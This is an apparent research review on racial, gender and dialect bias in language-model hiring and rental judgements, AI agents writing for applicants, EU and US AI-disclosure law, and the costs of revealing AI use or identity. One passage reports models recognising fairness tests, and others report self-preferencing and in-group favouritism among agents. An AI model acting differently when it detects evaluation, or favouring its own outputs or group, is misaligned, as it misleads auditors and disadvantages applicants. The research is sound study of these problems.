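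The strongest evidence that current models treat names alike comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested whether a finding about charitable aid also held for hiring, lending and medical triage. In the aid study, models favoured minority applicants when they rated aid requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when they ranked them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

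None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage in the aid study. In shortlisting, Black applicants had a disadvantage of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from a 0.5-point disadvantage to a 0.2-point advantage. The hiring data also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but the lending and triage data don't. The experiment used only 12 basic applications in each field, so it is better evidence about these models than about the variety of real applicants.

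By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gender gap. The researchers turned 2,484 public résumés into male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 1 to 2.8 percent. Racial differences varied from model to model.

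The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate these cues, the researchers swapped the wording between the male and female versions of 300 of the résumés. Replacing female-coded with male-coded wording raised the salary by 1 to 2.9 percent for all four models tested, in both roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter's role but only one in the expert's.

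This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' interviews but gave men higher salaries here. When the wording was held constant, its salaries were 0.4 percent lower for the male name, a difference that chance could explain. The gap in men's favour came from the descriptions. Some of that gap may not be discrimination, since a technical lead can reasonably earn more than a people manager. But a drafting agent that describes women as understanding and men as technical would lower women's salaries even if the employer's model ignored their names.

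The wording of the employer's instructions can also matter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and demands such as accepting only the top 10 percent of candidates to the instructions. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked, but intervening in the models' internal processing typically cut the gap to under 1 percent. Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions were only a few sentences long, so their result may not hold for a company that adds pages of its own hiring policy.

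Recent models show little sign of penalising Black names at the first yes-or-no decision, and there is fairly good evidence that some favour them. Estimates of pay are less reassuring for women. A user's agent usually can't tell which model an employer uses or how the employer has instructed it, so it can't know whether showing the name will help.

### How a test can create a gap or hide one

Results differ between studies partly because researchers ask models to judge résumés in different ways. Chen and Xiao gave nine models pairs of equally qualified résumés, 41,717 comparisons in all, and varied whether a tie was allowed. When the models had to pick a winner, they selected minority versions at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent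 of pairs a tie, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés one at a time, they treated the groups almost alike.

A small example shows how much a forced choice can magnify. If the Anglo version wins 72 of 100 comparisons and the minority version 28, the ratio is 0.39. Now suppose the model calls 94 of those pairs a tie and splits the other six in the same proportion. If the employer settles ties by lot, the minority version wins about 49 times and the Anglo version 51, a ratio of 0.95. (The 72 and 28 are invented to match the ratio.)

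Chen and Xiao attribute the result to the test format, because the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first and preferred résumés with an extra section to those without one. The same preference for fuller résumés may explain much of why versions with a list of languages beat versions without it in Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment. But employers sometimes have two equal candidates for one remaining interview, and if their software forbids ties, whatever breaks the tie decides who gets it. Employers should therefore allow ties and break them by drawing lots, and auditors should test the format the employer uses.

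The order of applications may matter more than the names on them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data don't establish which effect is larger. Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because the preferred position varies, an employer can't correct for it with a general rule. Running each comparison in both orders would help. So would shuffling the applications, because an alphabetical list could turn a preference for position into a gap between ethnic groups.

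Auditors can also create a gap by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the sample, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of agents that act on applications, describes how comparing more groups can also exaggerate a gap. Even if a model treats everybody alike, random noise makes the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four groups about 1.8 times as large as the gap between two. In that test, four of 34 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

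Other tests make a model look fairer than it is. In Roy and colleagues' tests, one model shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after they had removed three required qualifications from his résumé, although its score for him fell from 72 to 59.5. A model that shortlists everyone has no racial gap in its decisions, but it may have one in its scores, which would matter once the employer became more selective. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

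Models may also notice that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models, in an open question, what a request had been for. The models described 89 percent of comparisons of one application under four names as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 percent of comparisons between applications of varying quality. The researchers used the second, disguised kind for their ranking results, which makes their finding of no gap more convincing.

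### Dialect counts for more than the name

Models that treat names equally, or favour Black ones, may still penalise the way some Black Americans write. African American English has consistent grammatical rules, such as using "he be working" for something he does regularly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* describes the 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues that started this line of research. They gave models pairs of sentences that meant the same thing, one in African American English and one in standard English, and measured which adjectives the models linked to the speaker. Most models linked the African American version with worse traits than any human stereotypes about Black Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the text stated the speaker's race, the associations were more favourable. Using larger models or training them on human feedback didn't remove the hidden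 bias.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, compared the effects of names and dialect in 19 models. The models called a person hireable 3.1 percentage points more often when a short biography used a Black name instead of a white one, but 30.5 points less often when an introduction was in African American instead of standard English. All 19 models showed both patterns, though the dialect gap was statistically significant in only 14. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected name bias, the kind auditors look for most. If so, a model could pass an audit that only swaps names and still reject people for their dialect.

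The 30-point figure probably overstates the penalty that real applicants face. It comes from 15 pairs of introductions into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect. The penalty for a phrase or two could be much smaller, and many speakers switch to standard English when they apply for a job. Human recruiters might also penalise the same texts.

Comparing texts directly can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects usually grew when a model saw both tweets at once, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase. Training a model to give both tweets the same score wasn't a dependable fix,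 because it narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* extends the method to housing. It tested ten models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, with each model cast as someone judging a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with less favourable adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models therefore seem to react to a dialect's prestige as well as the group that speaks it. The study measured how likely each adjective was, not whether a model would reject a tenant. An AI wrote the Nigerian sentences.

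If a user writes in a stigmatised dialect, an agent could therefore help them much more by rewriting their messages in standard English than by removing their name. Users still face the full penalty if their agent passes on their words unchanged or if they write without an agent.

### Applicants who use the employer's model

An agent's writing style is also a cue, and some models favour their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models judge résumés written by people, by themselves and by other models. The models tended to prefer their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple measures that targeted the models' ability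 to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half.

This preference has nothing to do with race or gender, but it can produce a gap between groups that use the model at different rates. Suppose an employer's model shortlists 20 percent of applicants who write their own résumés and 28 percent of those who use the same model to write them. If 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants use it, the shortlisting rates are 24.8 and 23.2 percent. That gap of 1.6 points is as large as many of the name effects in Gao and colleagues' study. The figures are invented, though the 40 percent advantage is within the range Xu and colleagues found. An auditor who sends the same text under different names would miss this gap.

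The advantage also gives applicants a reason to guess which model an employer uses, or to send several versions of an application. An employer could reduce the advantage by having models from different companies score each application, or by first extracting the facts into a standard form. The form would also remove much of the applicant's dialect.

### Agents that favour their own group

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, the recipient may respond to the sender's group as well as to the message. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) tested this with meaningless groups. Twenty agents, half labelled "Kappa" and half "Tilon", interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each action raised or lowered trust by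 a fixed amount, and agents saw their trust scores before acting.

In all six models Lee tested, agents treated their own group better when they could see their partners' labels, and treated both groups alike when they couldn't. Llama's agents, for example, complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often and were more often neutral towards the other group. These differences added up to a trust gap of 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Making cooperation scarce didn't increase the gap.

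None of the models criticised or gossiped more once labels were visible, so an auditor who only counted each type of action would miss the favouritism. The auditor also has to check who received each action. The same applies to a rental agent that answers everybody politely but offers viewings mainly to one group.

The experiment differs greatly from a housing or job market. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the agents had little information besides a label, a trust score and a short memory. A landlord's agent would also consider rent and income, and might give the label less weight. The bias could be stronger for real groups, which carry stereotypes that "Kappa" does not, but it could also be weaker, because developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about invented names. Lee's result gives developers a reason to keep group labels out of messages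 between agents unless the task needs them, because seeing only the two agents' labels on each turn was enough to produce favouritism.

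## Telling recipients that an AI wrote or sent the message

AI disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI wrote or sent the message. It reveals nothing about the user's race or gender, but it may still change how the recipient treats the user, and the effect may be larger for some groups than for others.

A renter named Shanice Thomas could use AI in four ways when she writes to a landlord:

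- She has a model draft her inquiry, reads the draft and sends it as her own.
- She does the same but adds a line saying that she used AI.
- Her agent sends inquiries from her account, signs them "Shanice Thomas" and answers the replies.
- Her agent introduces itself as an AI agent that is looking for a flat on someone's behalf.

The landlord might read almost the same words in each case. European law now restricts which of these options Shanice's agent can use, while American law mostly lets her choose.

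### What European law requires of agents

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people who deal directly with a system know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

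The text the Commission approved in July applies the rule to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate contracts. An agent that writes to a landlord from Shanice's account therefore has to identify itself as an AI, for example with a label at the top of the email. A notice in the provider's terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is invisible metadata or a vague word such as "assistant". The agent also has to tell the truth whenever someone asks what it is. A provider could avoid these requirements only if it were obvious to the recipient that they were dealing with an AI, and the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt.

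This duty falls on the company that provides the agent, so Shanice breaks no rule if the agent makes no disclosure. The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on "deployers" (its word for users), but the provider's duties remain. A freelancer whose agent bids for work is using it professionally, so she isn't exempt, but Article 50 doesn't require her to label her bids. Its duties for deployers concern deepfakes, published texts on matters of public interest, and systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data. Someone who builds an agent for her own use might count as its provider, because the definition includes individuals and open-source systems get no exemption.

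If Shanice reads a draft and sends it herself, she is the one dealing with the landlord, and Article 50 doesn't entitle him to a notice. The European Commission requires that people have "properly reviewed and sent" such messages, and says the mere possibility of human review doesn't release the provider from the duty to give notice. It doesn't define a proper review, so it's unclear whether landlords are entitled to a notice when an agent asks its user to approve forty inquiries at once. Users of Freelancer.com's letter tool mostly sent the result within a minute, which is long enough to skim a letter but hardly long enough to check its claims.

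The rule may not apply in two other common situations. In the first, an agent only fills in an employer's web form and leaves any reply to the user. The Commission defines interaction as the capability for a two-way exchange, which this agent arguably lacks. In the second, only software reads the agent's messages, so nobody needs a notice. But an applicant's agent usually can't know whether a person will read the application, and the Commission expects an agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person.

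The guidelines also create a problem for anyone who uses an agent to avoid discrimination. According to the Commission, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and also name "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people know who is accountable. If providers follow this literally, a landlord in Berlin or Madrid will learn the renter's name from the agent's first message instead of at the viewing. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, and the Commission mentions nothing more when it describes what the notice must contain. A court might therefore accept "an AI agent writing for a prospective tenant" as sufficient disclosure. Until one does, a provider that withholds its users' names to protect them from discrimination takes a legal risk in Europe.

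### Private drafts that carry a hidden mark

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, and to make a detection tool available to people who come across the text. A landlord could then check whether AI wrote Shanice's inquiry, even though she sent it herself and didn't mention AI.

This duty has only just taken full effect. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August had to comply from that day, while older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever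 is higher.

The Commission requires providers to comply with data protection law and not to process information about who created the text, so the landlord should learn nothing about Shanice from a mark except that she used AI. A three-line inquiry may be too short for him to learn even that, because text watermarks usually work by slightly favouring certain words, and a detector needs a reasonably long passage to find the pattern. Providers only have to do what is technically feasible. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

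Providers have to mark AI summaries and AI rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning, but not spelling and grammar corrections, minor polishing or translations. This distinction could affect groups differently. A Polish speaker in Dublin who writes a careful inquiry in Polish and has a model translate it sends an unmarked message. If she writes rough English and asks the model to turn it into a good letter, the result probably carries a mark. It is also unclear whether the exception covers rewriting a message from a stigmatised dialect into standard English, since this could count as correcting grammar or as changing style. If recipients rarely check for marks, a mark would do the sender little harm compared with the dialect penalty that the rewriting avoids.

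### American laws mostly bind sellers

No American statute discussed here clearly requires a renter's or job applicant's agent to disclose that it is an AI. State legislatures mostly wanted to protect consumers from companies, and a person writing to a landlord or an employer is in the consumer's position.

California's law is the oldest of these, in force since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids "any person", including a private individual, to use an undisclosed bot. But it applies only if the person intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message's content, and does so to bring about a sale of goods or services or influence a vote. An agent that truthfully asks about a flat deceives nobody about the content. A tenancy also may not count as goods or services, and the legislature almost certainly didn't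 mean to cover job applications.

The law's definition of a bot is a further obstacle. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes it as an automated online account where a person does almost none or none of the activity. An email account that Shanice shares with her agent may not qualify. An agent with its own account that poses as a human car buyer and invents a rival offer would come much closer to breaking the law. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

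Maine's law applies even without intent to mislead. *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD* (FindLaw) requires a person who uses a chatbot in trade with a consumer to give clear notice if a reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a human. A landlord letting a flat isn't a consumer in that deal, and neither is an employer hiring someone. But the law could apply to a user who is selling something, if the buyer counts as a consumer.

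New Jersey's law comes closest to covering renters. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), anyone who uses a bot to communicate with a person about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate must say so at the start. This would seem to cover an AI agent that negotiates for a house buyer, but it is less clear whether the law covers a renter's inquiry about an advertised flat.

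Utah's AI disclosure law and several newer state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have little to do with an agent that emails a landlord. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a "supplier" in a consumer transaction must disclose the use of AI only when someone asks clearly and unambiguously whether they are dealing with AI. Members of regulated occupations have stricter duties. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes New York's and Connecticut's companion chatbot laws, which are already in force, and Washington's, which takes effect in January 2027. All three require a notice at the start of a conversation and usually another every three hours.

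| Law | Who must disclose | Does it cover a private person's agent writing to a landlord? | To an employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, notice to people | The agent's provider | Yes, if the agent itself deals with a person | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU, hidden mark | The AI system's provider | Yes, beyond standard editing | Yes, beyond standard editing |
| California, bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
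| New Jersey | Anyone who uses a bot in sales or advertising | Unclear | No |
| Maine | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with a consumer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Utah | Suppliers, if asked, and regulated professionals | No | No |
| Colorado (as of January 2026) | Those who use high-risk systems on consumers | Probably not | Probably not |
| Companion chatbot laws | Those who run the chatbots | No | No |

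By contrast, the Colorado law may entitle an applicant or renter to know that an employer's or landlord's AI is dealing with them, but it gives the employer or landlord no matching right to know about the applicant's or renter's AI. This is easy to defend when the recipient has more power and the agent only helps someone apply, but harder when the recipient is a private landlord with one flat who spends an evening answering forty agents.

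Businesses are also subject to general rules against deception, including the Federal Trade Commission Act. DLA Piper explains that this standard requires a company to disclose a chatbot only if the chatbot is unexpected and would affect what the consumer does. The standard does little to help a landlord who wants to know whether a renter wrote her own email.

### What disclosure costs the user

When Shanice can choose whether to disclose the AI's role, she has to weigh honesty and good manners against the risk that the landlord will think less of her. Schilke and Reimann's 2025 paper *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments on how admitting to using AI in one's work affects trust. People who admitted it were trusted less than those who said nothing, but people were trusted even less when someone else exposed them.

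This comparison matters more now that European providers have to mark AI-generated text. Suppose, using invented figures, that users lose 6 replies per 100 messages if they disclose the AI, and 9 per 100 if they don't and recipients detect it. Staying silent then gets more replies as long as recipients detect fewer than two in three AI messages. Detection is probably much rarer than that today. If email programs began to check for marks automatically, detection could become common within months, and users who had stayed silent for good reason would be worse off than those who had disclosed.

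Trust measured in an experiment also differs from replies to real messages. The recruiters in *Labor market signals* are closer to the case of an application. When they learned that applicants had used AI, they valued good human-written letters more. An employer who treats the letter as a writing sample has more reason than a landlord to care who wrote it. Managers in the large US rental experiment answered most inquiries, although they can hardly have believed that every renter had independently written the same stock sentence. This suggests that an AI label might reduce replies only slightly in renting, at least for a first inquiry, although a familiar template from a rental website may bother managers less than a message from an AI agent.

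An agent that presents itself as an agent may meet a different reaction from a person who admits to using one. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled "human" or "AI". Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Their combined payoff is highest if both cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The answers help distinguish players who exploited a partner they expected to cooperate from those who may only have been protecting themselves against defection.

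Participants cooperated 50.7 percent of the time with humans and 47.8 percent with AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their reasons for defecting differed more. Combining the published percentages shows that participants exploited AI partners in about 21 of 100 encounters and human partners in about 15. They seem to have felt less guilty about exploiting AI, even though they trusted it slightly more.

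A user's agent in a negotiation could meet the same attitude. The user loses any money that a recipient takes from the agent, but the recipient may not think of it that way. An agent might reduce the problem by saying that it is acting for a real person, as the European guidelines also require. The experiment offers no evidence on whether this would work, because its AI partners weren't acting for anybody.

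### Whether everyone pays the same

If disclosure reduced every group's reply rate by the same number of percentage points, the gap between groups would not change. The reduction could differ between groups if recipients more often suspect some groups of using AI when nobody has disclosed anything, or if they judge AI use more harshly in some groups.

In their 2025 paper *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma and colleagues ran three online experiments in which participants read profiles of fictional freelance writers. Participants said whether they suspected the writer of using AI, how good the writing was and whether they would hire the person. The experiments found some evidence that participants suspected certain demographic groups more than others. More consistently, suspicion lowered writers' evaluations and their chances of being hired, whatever group they belonged to.

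*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,026 software engineers reviewed the same code. Those who were told that its author had used AI rated the author 9 percent less competent on average. The reduction was 13 percent when the author was a woman and 6 percent when the author was a man. Women in software already face doubts about their competence, and reviewers may have taken the use of AI as confirmation. The result is more relevant to job applications than to rental inquiries, whose reviewers don't have the same reason to think about competence.

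These two kinds of inequality call for opposite policies. Let k be the number of replies per 100 that a user loses when the recipient believes an AI wrote the message, and let s be the share of recipients who believe this without a label. An unlabelled message then costs the user s × k replies per 100, and a labelled one costs k. Suppose that k is 6 for everyone, and that recipients suspect half of the messages from Black users but only 30 percent of those from white users. (These figures are also invented.)

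| | Black users lose | White users lose | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Everybody discloses | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Universal disclosure removes the extra gap by making everybody worse off. White users lose more than Black users, because recipients already suspected Black users more often. If instead recipients suspect both groups equally but the penalty k is larger for one group, universal disclosure widens the gap. With a suspicion rate of 40 percent for both groups, and penalties of 8 points for Black users and 4 for white users, the extra gap is 1.6 points without labels and 4 points with them.

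Neither calculation includes people who write their own messages. If recipients wrongly suspect one of them of using AI, a label on her own messages can't help her, because she has no AI use to disclose. Labels on other people's messages would help her only if recipients came to trust that a person had written any message without one. Europe's rules don't justify that trust, because a private AI draft needs no visible notice and a short AI text may not carry a readable mark.

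### Knowing that the other side has AI

Disclosure may also affect the person who receives it, as Bahmani (2026) found in two experiments for a doctoral thesis at York University in Toronto, *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*. Some negotiators learned that their opponent had used AI to train for the negotiation or to help with it. In the first experiment, people negotiated with each other in a laboratory. The second had a larger online sample, whose members believed they were negotiating with people but actually faced a standardised AI.

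Neither the negotiator's gender nor being told about the opponent's AI had an overall effect on results. But women tended to get worse deals when they were told, while men's results stayed about the same or rose slightly. Bahmani had expected the disclosure to make women anxious about confirming a stereotype and men anxious about their masculinity, but found support for neither explanation.

The evidence is fairly weak because the results were mixed and only partly supported the predicted difference between women and men. If the difference holds up, disclosure rules that let people decide how far to trust an AI could also lead women to settle for less. The user who discloses would gain from this, whereas people who disclosed AI use in Schilke and Reimann's experiments were trusted less. A recipient might be able to protect herself by using an agent too, or by checking the market price before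 answering, but neither experiment tested these remedies.

### When the agent has a gender of its own

An agent that introduces itself often has a name or a voice chosen by the company that provides it. Even if the agent hides the user's gender, its own name or voice can bring gender back into the exchange if recipients treat "Anna" differently from "Max".

In the cooperation game, partners had one of four gender labels as well as the label "human" or "AI". Bazazi and colleagues found that participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male, and that the order was the same for humans and AI. The following shares, worked out from the published percentages, combine both kinds of partner:

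| Partner's label | Participant cooperated | Defected, expecting defection | Defected, expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Male | 39.7% | 49.2% | 11.1% |

Participants were thus more likely to cooperate with a female-labelled partner and also more likely to exploit one. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections when the partner was a female AI. The agent's user earns more whenever the other side cooperates, whatever its motive, so a provider that wants to win negotiations would have a reason to give its agent a female name such as Anna. The provider would then profit from a stereotype about women, which each such agent might reinforce.

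The finding that participants cooperated more with female humans than with female AI is less certain. The difference was significant (p = 0.038), but it was one of several comparisons, and a joint test of all the groups found no significant difference. Judging by the margins of error, there were about 1,500 decisions for each kind of partner, so most participants made several. Tests that treat those decisions as independent make the results look more certain than they are. The paper is also inconsistent about distrust. According to its summary, participants distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in its results the share of defections due to distrust is highest against male humans.

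Women cooperated about equally with humans and AI, 52.9 and 51.9 percent of the time. Men cooperated with 47.9 percent of humans and 42.7 percent of AI partners, mainly because they exploited the AI more. Male recipients might therefore treat an agent worse if it identifies itself as an AI, though the difference is only just statistically significant.

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at a conference in August 2026, seems to point the other way. Participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. As in earlier research, they accepted less influence from women than from men. But they accepted as much influence from a female AI as from a male AI or a man. A second experiment with two types of task again found that the AI's gender made no difference.

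The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different behaviour. In the decision task, participants judged whether their partner was worth listening to, and people may doubt a woman's competence without extending that doubt to software. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they guessed whether their partner would be nice, and a female label may suggest niceness in a machine as much as in a person. A message from an agent usually calls for both judgements. A landlord, for example, decides whether to believe what the agent writes about the renter's income, and then how hard to bargain over the rent.

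The finding about influence suggests that disclosure could help some women. If a dealer gives less weight to arguments from a woman, her agent might be more persuasive if it identified itself as an AI than if it signed her name to the same arguments. This would work only if the dealer attributed the arguments to the agent. Once he knows that it speaks for Daniela Kuhn, he may discount them as hers. The experiment did not test this, because its AI partners were not representing women.

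Providers can also avoid giving the agent a gender, but recipients may still assume one. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people typically perceived ChatGPT as male, but as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. A name like "Rental Agent 4" and a plain style are probably the safest choice, though providers should test this too.

### Crossing the sender's name with the AI label

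None of the experiments described here shows how an AI label changes replies to real messages from senders of different races or genders. The study of software engineers comes closest, because it varied both the author's gender and the use of AI. But its participants rated the author's competence, rather than deciding whether to reply as a landlord or employer would. It also used the same code throughout, so it couldn't show what happens when AI changes the work.

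A correspondence experiment could fill this gap by sending matched inquiries under white and Black names in three versions: one written by a person, one written by an AI without saying so, and the same AI text with a label. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the AI's writing, including any suspicion it raises, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the label. If the label's effect differs between names, disclosure changes the racial gap. A fourth version, with the AI label on the human text, would show whether recipients object to AI in general or only to the way it writes. In a fifth, the agent could introduce itself.

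Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose reply rates are between 50 and 60 percent, as in the US rental market, and the label lowers them by 3 points more for Black senders than for white senders. Researchers would need about 8,500 messages for each combination of name and version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Two names and three versions would take about 51,000 messages, twice as many as the large rental experiment sent. Detecting a 3-point drop averaged over both names would take only a quarter as many. A small study could therefore show that disclosure lowers reply rates without detecting that the drop is twice as large for one group as for another.

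Researchers in Europe may be able to send messages from an undisclosed AI agent if they build it for the study and follow the usual rules of research ethics. The European Commission exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and gives the example of testing whether people can tell an AI from a human. An off-the-shelf commercial agent would still have to identify itself, so researchers couldn't use it for messages that don't disclose the AI.

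## Stating, hiding or changing identity on the user's behalf

People who ask an AI agent to find them a flat or a job usually describe what they want. Few of them add whether the agent may reveal their race, ethnicity or gender, so the agent needs a policy for users who have given no instruction. There are four main ones:

- **Omit.** The agent leaves out the name and any other identity cue it can find.
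- **Keep.** It passes on the cues in the user's own words, and neither adds nor removes any.
- **State.** It tells the recipient outright which group the user belongs to, for example with "As a Black woman". This is identity disclosure.
- **Ask.** It lets the user decide before it sends anything.

Experiments on human recipients support both hiding identity and stating it, depending on what the sender wants from them.

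### Job applicants who play down their race

Résumé whitening means concealing or playing down racial cues in a job application. Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) interviewed minority university students for *Whitened résumés* and found that some rejected the practice while others thought they needed it. Some students used a different first name, such as Luke instead of Lei. Others left out their work for ethnic organisations or described it differently.

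The researchers then sent employers whitened and unwhitened versions of invented résumés. Black applicants got callbacks about 10 percent of the time with unwhitened résumés and about 25 percent of the time when both the name and the experience were whitened. For Asian applicants, the rate rose from 11.5 to 21 percent. These differences are larger than in most experiments that vary only the name, probably because the unwhitened résumés also listed activities that indicated the applicant's race.

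In a laboratory study, minority applicants whitened their résumés less when an employer presented itself as valuing diversity. But in the experiment with real employers, those with diversity statements discriminated against unwhitened résumés about as much as the others did. An agent could easily make the same mistake as the applicants if it took a diversity statement in a job advertisement as a sign that the user's background would be welcome.

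### One photograph and two first names

San Millán, Polavieja and Gamundí (2025), in *Rental housing discrimination against Chinese minorities in Spain*, tested a similar change of name on landlords. Between January and April 2021, they contacted 1,600 private landlords in Madrid over WhatsApp. Each landlord heard from two invented men within an hour. One was called Antonio García, and the other had a Chinese surname and a profile photograph of an East Asian man. Every landlord saw the same photograph.

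For half of the landlords, this second man was named Wei Chen and his profile text was in Chinese characters. For the other half, he was named Manuel Chen and his profile text mixed Chinese with the word "Madrid". Children of Chinese immigrants in Spain often have Spanish first names, so the researchers expected landlords to assume that Manuel had grown up there.

| Applicant | Positive replies | Antonio García, same landlords | Gap (points) |
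|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Chen | 81.1% | 88.5% | 7.4 |
| Manuel Chen | 87.4% | 91.1% | 3.8 |

A Spanish first name reduced the discrimination but didn't end it. The gap for Manuel was about half the gap for Wei. San Millán and colleagues describe Manuel's disadvantage as only marginally significant, but their test doesn't account for him and Antonio writing to the same landlords. Of the landlords who replied positively to only one of the two men, 42 chose Antonio and 12 chose Manuel, a split that would rarely happen by chance.

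Since the face was the same, San Millán and colleagues conclude that landlords reacted mainly to how culturally foreign the man seemed and much less to his appearance. The first name and the profile text changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Every message was in fluent Spanish, and the gap might be larger for someone whose Spanish is poor.

In half of the messages, both men also mentioned a permanent job or a bank guarantee, as evidence that they could pay, and said they would live alone. This barely changed the gap for Wei or Manuel, so telling landlords more about the tenant's finances was no substitute for changing what they could infer about his background.

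Conditions in Madrid were unusually good for tenants at the time because the pandemic had moved many tourist flats onto the ordinary rental market, and landlords with few inquiries can't be choosy. Discrimination also varies by group. An older experiment in Madrid and Barcelona, which San Millán and colleagues cite, found that men with Spanish names got replies 72.8 percent of the time and men with Moroccan names 46.7 percent. An agent shouldn't assume that a finding about Chinese names also applies to Moroccan names.

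### Emails that mention the sender's race or gender

Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* (2024) describes a test of stating identity explicitly. Erika Kirgios, Aneesh Rai, Edward Chang and Katherine Milkman emailed 2,476 white male city councillors across the United States, posing as a student who dreamed of a career in politics and wanted advice. Some emails came from a name that suggested a white man, and others from a name that suggested a woman or a member of a racial or ethnic minority. In half of the emails, the student used the neutral phrase "young person", and in the other half, a phrase that stated the student's identity, such as "young Black woman".

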